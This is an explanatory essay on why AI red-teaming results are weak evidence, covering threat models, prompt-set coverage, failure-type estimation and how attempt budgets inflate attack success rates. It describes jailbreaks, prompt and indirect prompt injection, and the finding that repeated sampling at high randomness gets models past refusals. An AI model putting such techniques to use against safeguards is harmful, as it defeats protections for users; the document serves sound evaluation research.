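# The limits of AI red-teaming as scientific evidence

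## What red-teaming is and what is concluded from it

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful or forbidden behaviour in order to find its flaws. The testers may be employees of the company that built the system, outside specialists, volunteers at a public event or other AI models. They mostly test generative systems, such as language models, which answer a written prompt with text, and models that make images, audio or video. Developers commonly red-team a model before releasing it and summarise the results in a system card, the document in which they report the model's safety tests. Critics such as journalists, campaign groups, litigants and academic researchers also red-team systems they did not build and publish the failures.

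Both sides of an argument about whether a system is safe can cite red-teaming. How good the evidence is depends on what they want to conclude from it. People have used the term for quite different activities, so readers can learn little about the evidence from the term alone.

### From war games to prompts

The "red" in red-teaming comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red side. From the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Department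 of Defense set up formal red teams to challenge prevailing assumptions.

Microsoft established an AI red team in 2018, but the term became more widely known only after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. Their tasks included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a sum and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, published that October by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), pointed out that this was very different from a simulated break-in. The participants typed prompts, which is closer to stress-testing software than to attacking a network. By the following summer, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), most people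 at the conference used "AI red-teaming" as shorthand for adversarial testing by prompt.

Majumdar and his co-authors think red-teaming has lost something valuable. In their account, it began as an exercise in critical thinking that could start before a system was built. A team might ask whether a problem needed AI at all, or how an adversary could repurpose the planned system. Majumdar and his co-authors object to exercises that aim to collect as many "gotcha" flags as possible from a finished model. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't rest on a count of exercises, and they concede that practices from cybersecurity may not transfer to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic. Still, the shift they describe changes what red-teaming produces, from arguments about assumptions to counts of bad responses, which people turn into percentages.

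### How an exercise runs

Suppose a pharmacy has a customer chatbot that must never disclose one customer's prescriptions to another. The testers' goal is to make it do so. They also need a threat model, which is a description of who might attack and with what aim, resources and access. In this case, the attacker might be a stranger with an ordinary account, no technical skill and an afternoon to spare. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* makes a comparison with a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank gives them lockpicks if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears con artists. Either choice leaves the other threat largely untested.

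The testers then ask the chatbot outright. If it refuses, they rephrase, invent a pretext or try a jailbreak, which is an input designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A judge, which may be a person, a word filter or another model, decides whether each response counts as a disclosure. Finally, somebody writes a report that may describe the failures, give an attack success rate, or both. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved, under a stated rule for counting attempts.

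Red teams can work in different orders. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes Microsoft's practice, advises starting from a possible real-world harm and working back to how someone might cause it. Its scheme also includes benign users who encounter a failure by accident.

### Four conclusions from one exercise

Suppose the pharmacy's testers hold 200 conversations, and in six of them the chatbot discloses a stranger's prescription.

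One transcript is enough to show that the chatbot can fail in this way, as long as the transcript is genuine and the judge read it correctly. This is true regardless of how the testers chose their prompts, how many they discarded or what they hoped to find.

How often it happens is harder to say. Six in 200 is exactly 3 per cent of those conversations. Readers will take that figure as a harm rate, the probability that one trial of a stated kind produces a harmful result. It estimates that probability only if the 200 conversations represent the stated kind and the judge's errors are known or small. Even then, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 1 to 6 per cent. The figure may also be far too high for ordinary customers, most of whom never try to extract a stranger's prescription, and too low for a determined thief, who would keep trying after the afternoon was over. The organisers of the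 2024 DEF CON exercise partly addressed this by no longer accepting a single bad response and requiring participants to show that their input was statistically likely to produce one.

Suppose the pharmacy now tests a rival chatbot and counts two disclosures in 200. To conclude that the rival is safer, it needs two rates obtained in the same way, with the same goals, equal effort and the same standard of judgement. If the testers worked out their best prompts on the first chatbot and then reused them on the second, the second had an easier test. The counts are also small. If the two chatbots were equally prone to disclosure, more than a quarter of such tests would still show a gap at least this wide. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point with a medical trial. The statement that 65 per cent of patients survived on a new treatment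 and 40 per cent on the old one is a descriptive claim about those patients. The statement that the new treatment will do better for patients in general is an inferential claim about an estimand, the quantity in the world that a measured number is meant to estimate. Calling the new treatment superior is an evaluative claim, since side effects and cost might count too. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, but mismatches of that sort are common when attack success rates are compared.

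Last, the pharmacy wants to know whether the rival is safe enough to release. If its true disclosure rate is 1 per cent among people who try, and they hold 10,000 such conversations a month, there will be about 100 disclosures a month. Whether that is tolerable depends on how a disclosure affects the customer, how often the telephone line that the rival replaces makes the same mistake, and failures nobody tested, such as wrong advice about doses. Red-teaming reports seldom contain this evidence. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search. That gap weakens claims of danger as much as claims of safety. Nor can any amount of testing determine how safe is safe enough, because that is a judgement about acceptable harm.

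People skip these steps often enough that CSET (2025), summarizing a workshop on AI testing, complained that an indicator of a model's potential to fail "is often treated as a guarantee". Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) had warned against using red-teaming as a seal of approval, since it can assess a system only on the tests given. How much can be concluded from a test that finds no failures is a separate statistical question.

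### What early practice looked like

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared the term "red-teaming" with what testers do in practice. They examined six publicly documented exercises, including the 2023 DEF CON event and tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. Practices differed in their purpose, which organisers often left vague, in the version of the system tested, in the setting (who tested, with what resources and methods) and in the decisions that followed.

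Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the six exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Testers short of time kept returning to the same risk because they could easily get harmful responses there. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only three of them. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt solely with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 solely with risks that are unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data.

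Feffer and colleagues applied the phrase "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them, to the use of red-teaming as an answer to regulators' worries about every possible risk. They feared approval-stamping, in which a company can announce that it red-teamed a model without saying what it found or fixed. But they also wrote that, in every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

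The six cases came from news stories and companies' own publications, so they show how much practice varied but not what was typical. They are also old by the standards of the field, but the complaint has lasted. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a 2026 DEF CON poster by Ji and Shea-Blymyer of CSET, draws on interviews with 17 practitioners and still lists problems including inconsistent testing, inconsistent reporting and a lack of scientific grounding.

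### Selection without dishonesty

When a red-teaming exercise has few fixed rules, the people running it make many choices that can bias the result. They can cherry-pick, which means choosing which tests to run or report because of the conclusion they support. If unwelcome results stay unpublished, the resulting distortion is called the file-drawer effect. Both problems stem from what psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom, the many free choices in designing and analysing a study, each of which gives the researcher another chance at a striking result.

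Decisions about what to count can change the pharmacy's rate substantially. Suppose the chatbot made up the prescription in two of the six disclosures. If false disclosures do not count, the rate falls from 3 per cent to 2. Suppose also that in 50 other conversations the chatbot had lost its connection to the customer records and had nothing to disclose. Excluding those conversations but counting the false disclosures gives six in 150, or 4 per cent. A careful analyst could defend either 2 or 4 per cent. But an analyst who sees the totals before deciding what to count may be biased, because people tend to check results that surprise them more closely than results they expected. Preregistration, which means recording a test's plan and decision rules before running it, is intended to prevent this bias.

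*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 such practices and marks which of them could plausibly happen by accident. These include choosing an easier benchmark and tuning a competitor's system less carefully than one's own. The paper classes withholding negative studies as deliberate, but researchers can do this without intending to deceive. If ten teams probe a model, nine may find nothing they consider worth writing up, while the tenth publishes a failure. As Leech and colleagues observe, the literature as a whole can mislead even if every paper in it is flawless. The paper shows that these practices exist but does not estimate how common they are, and its examples come mostly from benchmarks of ability, where everyone wants a high score.

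Two studies suggest that red-teaming can be selective without anyone intending to mislead. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the area of risk named in the testers' instructions affected what an exercise elicited about as much as the choice of model did. Whoever writes the instructions therefore partly selects the results, perhaps without noticing. Drawing on interviews, *Organization Matters* (2025) attributes the form red-teaming takes inside organisations to resistance, inertia and mediocrity.

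Incentives influence which red-teaming results are reported and what is concluded from them. A developer that wants to sell a model gains from a short list of failures, preferably ones it has already fixed, and is tempted to treat that list as evidence that the model is safe to release. Feffer and colleagues suspected that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, because of conflicts of interest, while outside teams that might recommend it lack the power to block one. A critic gains from a failure vivid enough to support a headline, a campaign or a lawsuit, has little reason to publish the attempts that the model refused, and is tempted to present a single failure as a frequent one. Both have some reason to be careful, since a company or a newspaper can lose its reputation over a false claim.

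### The defence from discovery

Many practitioners would answer that these criticisms hold red-teaming to a standard it never adopted. One of Bullwinkel and colleagues' eight lessons is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking." A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, measures harms that somebody has already defined. When a model gains a new ability, no benchmark for the resulting harm exists yet, and a red team has to work out what the harm might be. Microsoft's team did this for a model's ability to persuade by building a working demonstration of an automated telephone scam, which didn't need to produce a rate to be useful. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize the numbers but agree that red-teaming traditionally served to gather qualitative information about weaknesses.

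The defence that red-teaming is meant for discovery holds when the conclusion is that a failure is possible. A tester who follows hunches to the weakest spot finds more flaws per hour than one who samples at random. However, this biases any estimate of how often the system fails, because the weakest spot does not represent the rest. Some accounts of red-teaming also go beyond discovery. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of red-teaming as coverage, a comprehensive view of all the ways in which a system can do harm, which is much harder to achieve than finding some of them. According to CSET, numerical summaries such as the attack success rate have become a primary feature of most red-teaming reports. A developer or critic who presents such a number as evidence of how safe a system is treats red-teaming as measurement, which the defence does not cover.

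## Choosing what to test, and what is left untested

Coverage is how much of the space of possible failures a test has examined. It depends mostly on choices made before testing starts, including who the testers are, which harms they look for, which attackers and customers they imitate, and which languages, product version and tools they use. A headline figure can fall by more than half between two tests that differ in such choices. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), adding jailbreaks to harmful prompts raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap for text systems in the previous release was 19.8 points. The paper warns against taking the drop as direct evidence of better safety, because the two releases differed in their systems, prompts, attacks and evaluators.

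### Before the first prompt

Testers trying to make a pharmacy's chatbot disclose a prescription may never notice that it gives wrong advice about doses. The threat model narrows the search further, because a stranger with an ordinary account will try different things from a jealous husband who knows his wife's date of birth, or from an employee with a staff login. Some failures need no attacker. CSET describes one threat model in which an outsider tricks a company's e-mail assistant into leaking data, and another in which a chatbot gives false legal advice to people who don't know it might be wrong. Testers imitating the outsider have no reason to ask an honest question about tenancy law.

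Testers also choose what to test, perhaps without realising it, when they pick their software. CSET examined 23 tools for red-teaming and related work, 18 of which can run tests directly on a system. Each tool has, in effect, a built-in threat model, which depends on the formats it handles, the data that comes with it and how much it automates. Garak, from the chip company Nvidia, focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker uses oddly formatted text to make a model disregard its earlier instructions. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, lets users choose the threat model, but they must supply their own prompts and write some code. A team without programmers will therefore tend to test for the threats the toolmaker had in mind.

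The product being tested keeps changing. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a Data & Society report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews with practitioners and participants and on observation of three public events. One interviewee, who works on AI safety in industry, said her team runs a full exercise only for major releases, because repeating it for every change of settings would cost too much and slow down experiments. Customers may therefore be using a version that nobody has red-teamed.

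Testers can also examine too little of the product. The pharmacy's chatbot can disclose a real prescription only if it can reach the customer records, so a test of the language model alone would miss that failure. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) audits safety tests for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one of its cases, an agent replied to the correct e-mail thread but took the payment link from a different one, a pattern that no existing benchmark covered. The audit gives each model an "uncovered rate", which rises as newly generated cases expose more failures that existing benchmarks don't cover. For e-mail tasks, the rate ranged from 9.8 for GPT-5 to 45 for Qwen3-32B. If those gaps are real, the older benchmarks overstate the safety of some models much more than others.

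The choice of test language is easy to overlook. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, observe that most testing is in English. They cite JailBench, a set of Chinese prompts with its own categories of harm, which exposed serious weaknesses that English-centred sets had missed.

### No register of prompts

Red-teamers cannot sample prompts the way a pollster samples voters. A pollster can draw names at random from the electoral register, where each voter counts once, and can estimate the sampling error because every voter has a known chance of selection. Red-teamers have no comparable list of prompts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different strings of 20 words, and even if the gibberish that makes up most of them were discarded, each remaining prompt would still need a weight. Nobody knows how much weight to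 give a worried husband's question about his wife's tablets relative to a request that a fraudster has spent a week refining.

Developers cannot supply the list either. They often have a limited idea of how people will use a general-purpose model, as Singh and colleagues explain, and they do not fully know what is in its training data, so they cannot easily predict what it has learned to do.

Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to write the weights down in a goal distribution, the part of their threat model that states which harmful requests are of interest and how often each kind should come up. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot fails on 6 per cent of attempts to extract a prescription and 1 per cent of attempts to get dangerous advice about doses. The attack success rate is 3.5 per cent if the two goals have equal weight, but 1.5 per cent if nine attempts in ten concern doses. Each figure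 is correct for its distribution. If the distribution is written down, a reader who disagrees with it can at least change the weights and recalculate.

### How practitioners build prompt sets

Testers often use a set of prompts that somebody has put together rather than a random sample. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had worked with such sets. Twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones. Twenty of the 22 thought of red-teaming as exploring an enormous space of possible prompts, and one called it "a giant space" that nobody could cross. Several named coverage and diversity as goals.

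People who reused a dataset also adopted its definition of harm. One interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy of risks, but the taxonomy itself may leave some risks out. Another had chosen mostly prompts about illegal acts, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. People who built their own datasets had to make similar decisions. A team building a dataset about social stigmas kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. These decisions are defensible, but each removes a class of failures from the test, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell which ones are missing.

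Large test sets can also be less varied than they seem. One practitioner found that BeaverTails, a public dataset with more than 100 labelled harmful actions, consisted mostly of the same actions reworded. Another had the same complaint about AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

Some practitioners tried to avoid inheriting categories. One fixed 22 categories before starting. Another collected conversations in which real users had tried to get round a chatbot's restrictions, then sorted the conversations into six types of risk. Sorting afterwards can catch unexpected harms that fixed categories might miss, but it relies more on the sorter's judgement.

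The interviews also show why a generic test set works poorly across languages and countries. One participant asked a model in two languages whether long use of a mobile phone would harm his eyesight. In English it gave a harsh and sarcastic warning, while in Chinese it told him not to worry and to keep using the phone. Another, working outside his home country, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the two countries' laws differed. Yet none of the 22 participants had worked with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming, and 19 had studied only single questions and answers without follow-up. Participants tended to assess risk for people in general and seldom asked whether a response might be worse for a child or an elderly person.

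Alvarado Garcia and her co-authors recommend building tests around particular communities and the places where people will use the system. This suits the pharmacy, which knows its customers, but is harder for someone publishing a dataset that strangers will run on models with no fixed use. The study is also better evidence about public datasets than about the private work of AI companies, because 15 of the 22 participants were doctoral students and only three came from industry. But the researchers first approached the people behind the most downloaded and cited work, so the habits reported in the study probably affect many later tests.

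### Who does the testing

Testers look for what they know about. The practitioners who spoke to Singh and colleagues wanted some testers who understand AI systems, some who know the field in which a system will be used, and some who know from experience what a particular group finds harmful. A doctor who also does machine-learning research said that good results on medical licensing questions do not reflect the practice of medicine, and that practising doctors know where a model is likely to fail. At the 2023 DEF CON event, a student asked a model about the small Indian town she came from, which few testers from elsewhere would have thought to do, and got only a general answer.

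Experts disagreed about whom to recruit. One, who worked on AI governance, complained that organisers use "people you pick off the street", with no training in testing, and then expect others to trust the results. An auditor of algorithms thought that experts like herself were less representative of the public who would use these systems. Both have a point, because testers who know little about AI models may not know where to begin, while those who know a lot may keep looking for failures they have seen before. Another auditor asked how anyone could know that a group of experts would cover all the issues that matter. The missing register is therefore a problem for choosing testers as well as prompts.

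Confidentiality agreements, which companies often require outside testers to sign, can also narrow a test. Some testers told Singh and colleagues that they had avoided raising a safety issue with the company that hired them, because they might want to write about it later and feared breaking the agreement.

An early exercise at Anthropic shows how testers' circumstances can affect which attacks they produce. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to attack a language model. Singh and colleagues recount that the instructions were deliberately open and left the workers to decide what counted as harmful. Some workers wrote one template, which asked for an insulting term for X beginning with Y, and ran through many values of X and Y without considering whether the attacks were useful. This let them finish more tasks and earn more, and Singh and colleagues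 attribute such shortcuts to low pay. Anyone who counted attacks by category in a collection like that might conclude that insults were the model's main weakness, when insults were common partly because they were quick to produce.

### What the prompts represent

A set of test prompts can cover many categories and still contain prompts that do not belong in them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large study of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 uses that major AI providers forbid. Depending on the model, between 31 and 52 per cent of the prompts succeeded without any jailbreak. In some categories, 80 to 94 per cent did. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless.

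The adult-content prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the providers' policies would forbid a model to answer. In the political activities category, Chu and colleagues had reported attack success of over 80 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts in that category and judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly break no rule. So between one and eight of the ten test for banned political uses, depending on how one treats the borderline cases. Another reader might sort a prompt or two differently. But a model does nothing wrong by answering the two harmless prompts, and those answers alone could add 20 percentage points to the category's success rate.

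Without misreporting any responses, a critic could therefore raise a success rate by including questions that any model ought to answer, and a developer could lower it by including crude requests that every model refuses.

A test set made up entirely of harmful prompts may still look nothing like what a deployed system receives. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity both by wording, with more weight on unusual words, and by meaning, using a neural network. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another but 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the user queries. On separate measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the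 user queries, so running both does not represent ordinary use much better than running one.

Nobody designs attack prompts to resemble ordinary traffic, so it is unsurprising that they don't. The difference matters when someone applies a rate from such a benchmark to ordinary customers, but it does not show that the benchmarks misrepresent attackers. As Kaur says, a benchmark could be far from ordinary use and close to real attacks, which is what its designers intend. To check whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, researchers would need a large public collection of them. Kaur knows of none, and thinks that building one should take priority over enlarging the existing benchmarks.

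She also points out, on logical grounds alone, that however many prompts of one kind a system handles safely, it could fail at any rate on another kind, unless there is some reason to think the two are linked. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot discloses prescriptions only when the request is in Welsh. A million English prompts would not reveal this, yet if most of the pharmacy's customers wrote in Welsh, most of its conversations could be at risk.

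A fixed set has a further weakness once developers know what is in it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that many evaluations report attack success with too little attention to novelty and the range of categories. This makes it hard to tell whether a system has become more secure in general or only against familiar attacks. The paper's automated tester is designed to find attacks that are varied as well as successful, which should help, but someone still has to decide what counts as a different attack.

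### Estimating the failures nobody has found

Testers cannot list every failure, but the failures they find give some information about the ones they miss. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from about half a hectare of rainforest. They identified 6,144 species and had certainly missed some. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods to fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs to find bugs in software. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and the behaviour it triggers corresponds to a species. In red-teaming, each attack would be an insect and each type of failure a species.

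Suppose testers make 1,000 attacks on a pharmacy's chatbot and sort the failures into types, such as disclosing a prescription to someone who claims to be a carer. Fifteen types turn up only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack will reveal a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of attacks, which here is 15/1,000, or 1.5 per cent.

This works because whichever of the 1,000 attacks came last would have revealed a new type only if no other attack had produced that type. Exactly 15 of the attacks meet that condition.

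A second formula, Chao1, gives a lower bound on the number of types still unseen. It divides the square of the number seen once by twice the number seen twice, which gives 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5. That would be roughly the number missing if every type were equally easy to trigger, but some are much harder to trigger than others, so there are probably more. The two estimates together suggest that the missing types are numerous but rare. If there are 22 or 23 of them and together they account for 1.5 per cent of attacks, each would turn up on average about once in 1,500 attacks. That rate may be acceptable for a harmless failure but not for a catastrophic one.

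The same counts can help a team decide whether to continue testing. Another 1,000 attacks on the chatbot should reveal about 11 new types, according to a formula that *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) takes from ecology. By then, the chance that the next attack would reveal a new type would have fallen to about 0.8 per cent.

These estimates depend on small counts and on how people decide which failures belong to the same type. Suppose a colleague argues that two of the 15 types seen once are the same. Merging them leaves 13 types seen once and six seen twice, which reduces the lower bound on undiscovered types by about a third, from about 22 to about 14.

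More seriously, the method assumes that each attack is an independent draw from an unchanging process, whereas human testers learn as they go. If every tester who finds a weakness immediately tries variations on it, almost no type of weakness appears only once, and the Good-Turing estimate falls towards zero however much remains undiscovered. Anthropic's crowdworkers used templates, which would have had much the same effect. If testers instead move on to something different after every success, nearly every type appears only once and the estimate is too high.

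The estimates can still be fairly accurate when testing is adaptive. Böhme tried them on six open-source programs with a fuzzer that builds new inputs from earlier ones that did something interesting. Over a total of 8.2 months of running time, the errors were reasonably small and shrank as the number of inputs grew. But fuzzers produce far more inputs than any human red team could. Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion a day at the time. Human testers also get bored, follow hunches and read about new jailbreaks, so their testing can change in ways that a fuzzer's does not.

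A red team could come closer to meeting the assumptions by separating exploration from estimation. After the testers have finished looking for weaknesses, they could fix an automated attack generator and its settings, stop it from learning, and draw 1,000 attacks from it at random. The result would apply to that generator and that version of the chatbot. It would provide little evidence about a criminal with a different method, because the criminal's attacks would not come from the same process. It would also miss any failure that the judge cannot recognise. Böhme notes the same limit in fuzzing, where the guarantees hold only for the kinds of vulnerability that the analysis can detect.

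Researchers have begun to use these statistics on language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses them to estimate how many theorems a model knows. Applications to red-teaming are harder to find. Red teams could start by publishing how many types of failure they saw once, how many they saw twice, and the rule they used to tell types apart.

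## How the number of attempts changes the success rate

An attack success rate is the share of goals that testers achieve, so it does not show how many attempts each goal took. If the pharmacy's testers obtain prescriptions for 20 out of 50 customers, the rate is 40 per cent whether they asked once per customer or 500 times. The attempt budget is the number of tries, hours or conversations a tester is allowed for each goal. Changing it can move a result from near 0 to near 100 per cent while the system stays the same.

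### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each attempt to obtain a particular prescription succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that the tester gets the prescription at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
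| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

In the middle row, the pharmacy can truthfully say that its chatbot withstands 99 per cent of attacks, while a critic who tries 392 times per customer can truthfully say that it reveals 98 per cent of the prescriptions. A reader who sees only one of these claims will misjudge the chatbot.

In two public competitions, only a small share of attacks worked, but attackers succeeded at least once against every model. In the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules. Just over 62,000 attempts worked, or about 3.4 per cent, yet the participants got every model to show every forbidden behaviour on the list. A later contest tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions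 in material that an AI agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent depending on the model, and at least one success against each.

### When some goals are harder than others

Real attempts seldom follow the formula exactly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong prompt injections succeeded against the model 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. Starting from 4.7 per cent, the formula predicts 38 per cent within ten attempts and 99 per cent within 100.

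The most likely explanation is that some goals are much harder than others. For example, two chatbots might each disclose a customer's prescription in 1 per cent of attempts, averaged over all customers. The first discloses at that rate for every customer. The second discloses 10 per cent of the time for one customer in ten and never for the rest. Fifty tries per customer will extract about 40 per cent of the prescriptions from the first chatbot but only 10 per cent from the second, and no number of tries will raise that 10 per cent. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore overstates the success rate over repeated attempts whenever goals differ in this way.

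It is also easy to underestimate the success rate. A tester might try each goal 100 times, calculate a separate p for each, and use those values to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Any goal that was never achieved in the first 100 tries then gets a p of zero, as if it could never be achieved. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two models and two judges. The predictions missed the true rate at 1,000 tries by an average of 12 percentage points. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the method predicted 77 per cent when the true rate was 93 per cent.

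Their own method assumes that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, so a goal with no successes so far still has a small chance of success. This cut the average error to 1.7 points. Under that assumption, the share of goals with no successes after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where the tester estimates α from the data. If 40 per cent of goals have no successes after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 40 × (100/1,000)^0.4, or 16 per cent, will have none after 1,000. The estimate of α holds only for the attack, model, judge and requests that produced it.

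The ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts because their success rates grow at different speeds. Of two methods that Feng and colleagues tried on GPT-4.1-mini, one had the higher success rate after one attempt but the lower rate by the fifteenth. A claim that one method is stronger is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

### What a success rate estimates

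Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity that a success rate estimates as the probability of success on a goal drawn from a distribution of goals. The threat model specifies that distribution, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack. The definition also includes a rule for combining the attempts at each goal into one verdict. Kaur makes the related point that harm rates depend on the testing procedure as well as the model, so they can change when the model has not.

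The success rate also depends on the rule for combining attempts, which is easy to overlook. Suppose testers try five pretexts on each of five customers, and each pretext works on only one customer, a different one each time. If a customer counts as soon as any pretext works, the success rate is 100 per cent. If the testers report the best single pretext, it is 20 per cent. Published papers have called both of these "Top-1". *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a much stricter rule, under which an attack must succeed on all k tries. An attack that works nine times in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it has only a 35 per cent chance of succeeding on all ten. The stricter rule suits a researcher who wants to know whether an attack is reliable, but a thief who needs one prescription only has to succeed once.

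Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for using two rates to conclude which system is safer or which attack is stronger. The estimands must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. A bigger sample cannot make up for a failure of either condition. If the pharmacy allows 50 tries per customer against the rival chatbot and one against its own, testing more customers makes each rate more precise but does not make the two rates comparable.

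A comparison between two tests can be invalid because the prompts are not really harmful, like the questions about dating apps, or because the judge makes mistakes. It can be invalid even when both tests follow the same procedure. If a developer has trained the new version of a model on the test prompts, the test no longer measures what it did before.

### 0.89 against 0.31

Their main example is a study in which Huang and colleagues compared two attack methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

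For Generation Exploitation, the researchers collected eight responses to each prompt under each of 49 model settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one. For GCG, they collected one response per prompt. The 0.89 success rate for Generation Exploitation therefore estimates how often the top-scored of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 for GCG estimates how often a single response does.

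Either a very weak attack or a strong one could produce the higher figure, so we can't tell from the two figures which method is better. If all prompts were equally hard, a method that worked on 0.56 per cent of single tries would succeed on 89 per cent of prompts within 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison. GCG went through 500 versions of its attack on each prompt to arrive at the one that Huang and colleagues tested. Huang and colleagues could instead have tested 392 of those versions and counted a success if any of them worked.

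Chouldechova and colleagues then re-ran the Generation Exploitation experiments, with 49 responses to every prompt at every setting. On the same model, a single response succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at nearly all settings. That is lower than GCG's 31 per cent, although the two figures come from separate runs. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steeply as the settings made the model's output more random. More randomness reduced the chance of success on many prompts but raised it slightly above zero on others, and a prompt with a 2 per cent chance of success on each try has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 49.

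Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone could raise the success rate. The large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues had given 17 methods about 50 tries per prompt, but its baseline, the same prompts with no jailbreak, got one response each. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain prompts 50 tries on Llama 2 7B Chat at a highly random setting, the success rate reached 0.83. In the original study, the best method scored 0.88 (±0.04) on that model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that 0.83 and 0.88 are not directly comparable because the two studies used different judges, though they expect the judges to agree on most responses. Because many of the prompts were harmless in the first place, the 0.83 is better evidence that 50 tries can account for much of a jailbreak's apparent success than it is evidence of danger.

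In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response to each request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 responses to each, the judge that followed the most detailed written criteria found at least one success for half the requests, and one of the researchers, reading informally, found at least one for about 42 per cent. If all the requests were equally hard, a success rate of 0.7 per cent per response would produce at least one success in 100 tries for about half of them. At that rate, a test that took one response to each of the 50 requests would find no successes about seven times in ten.

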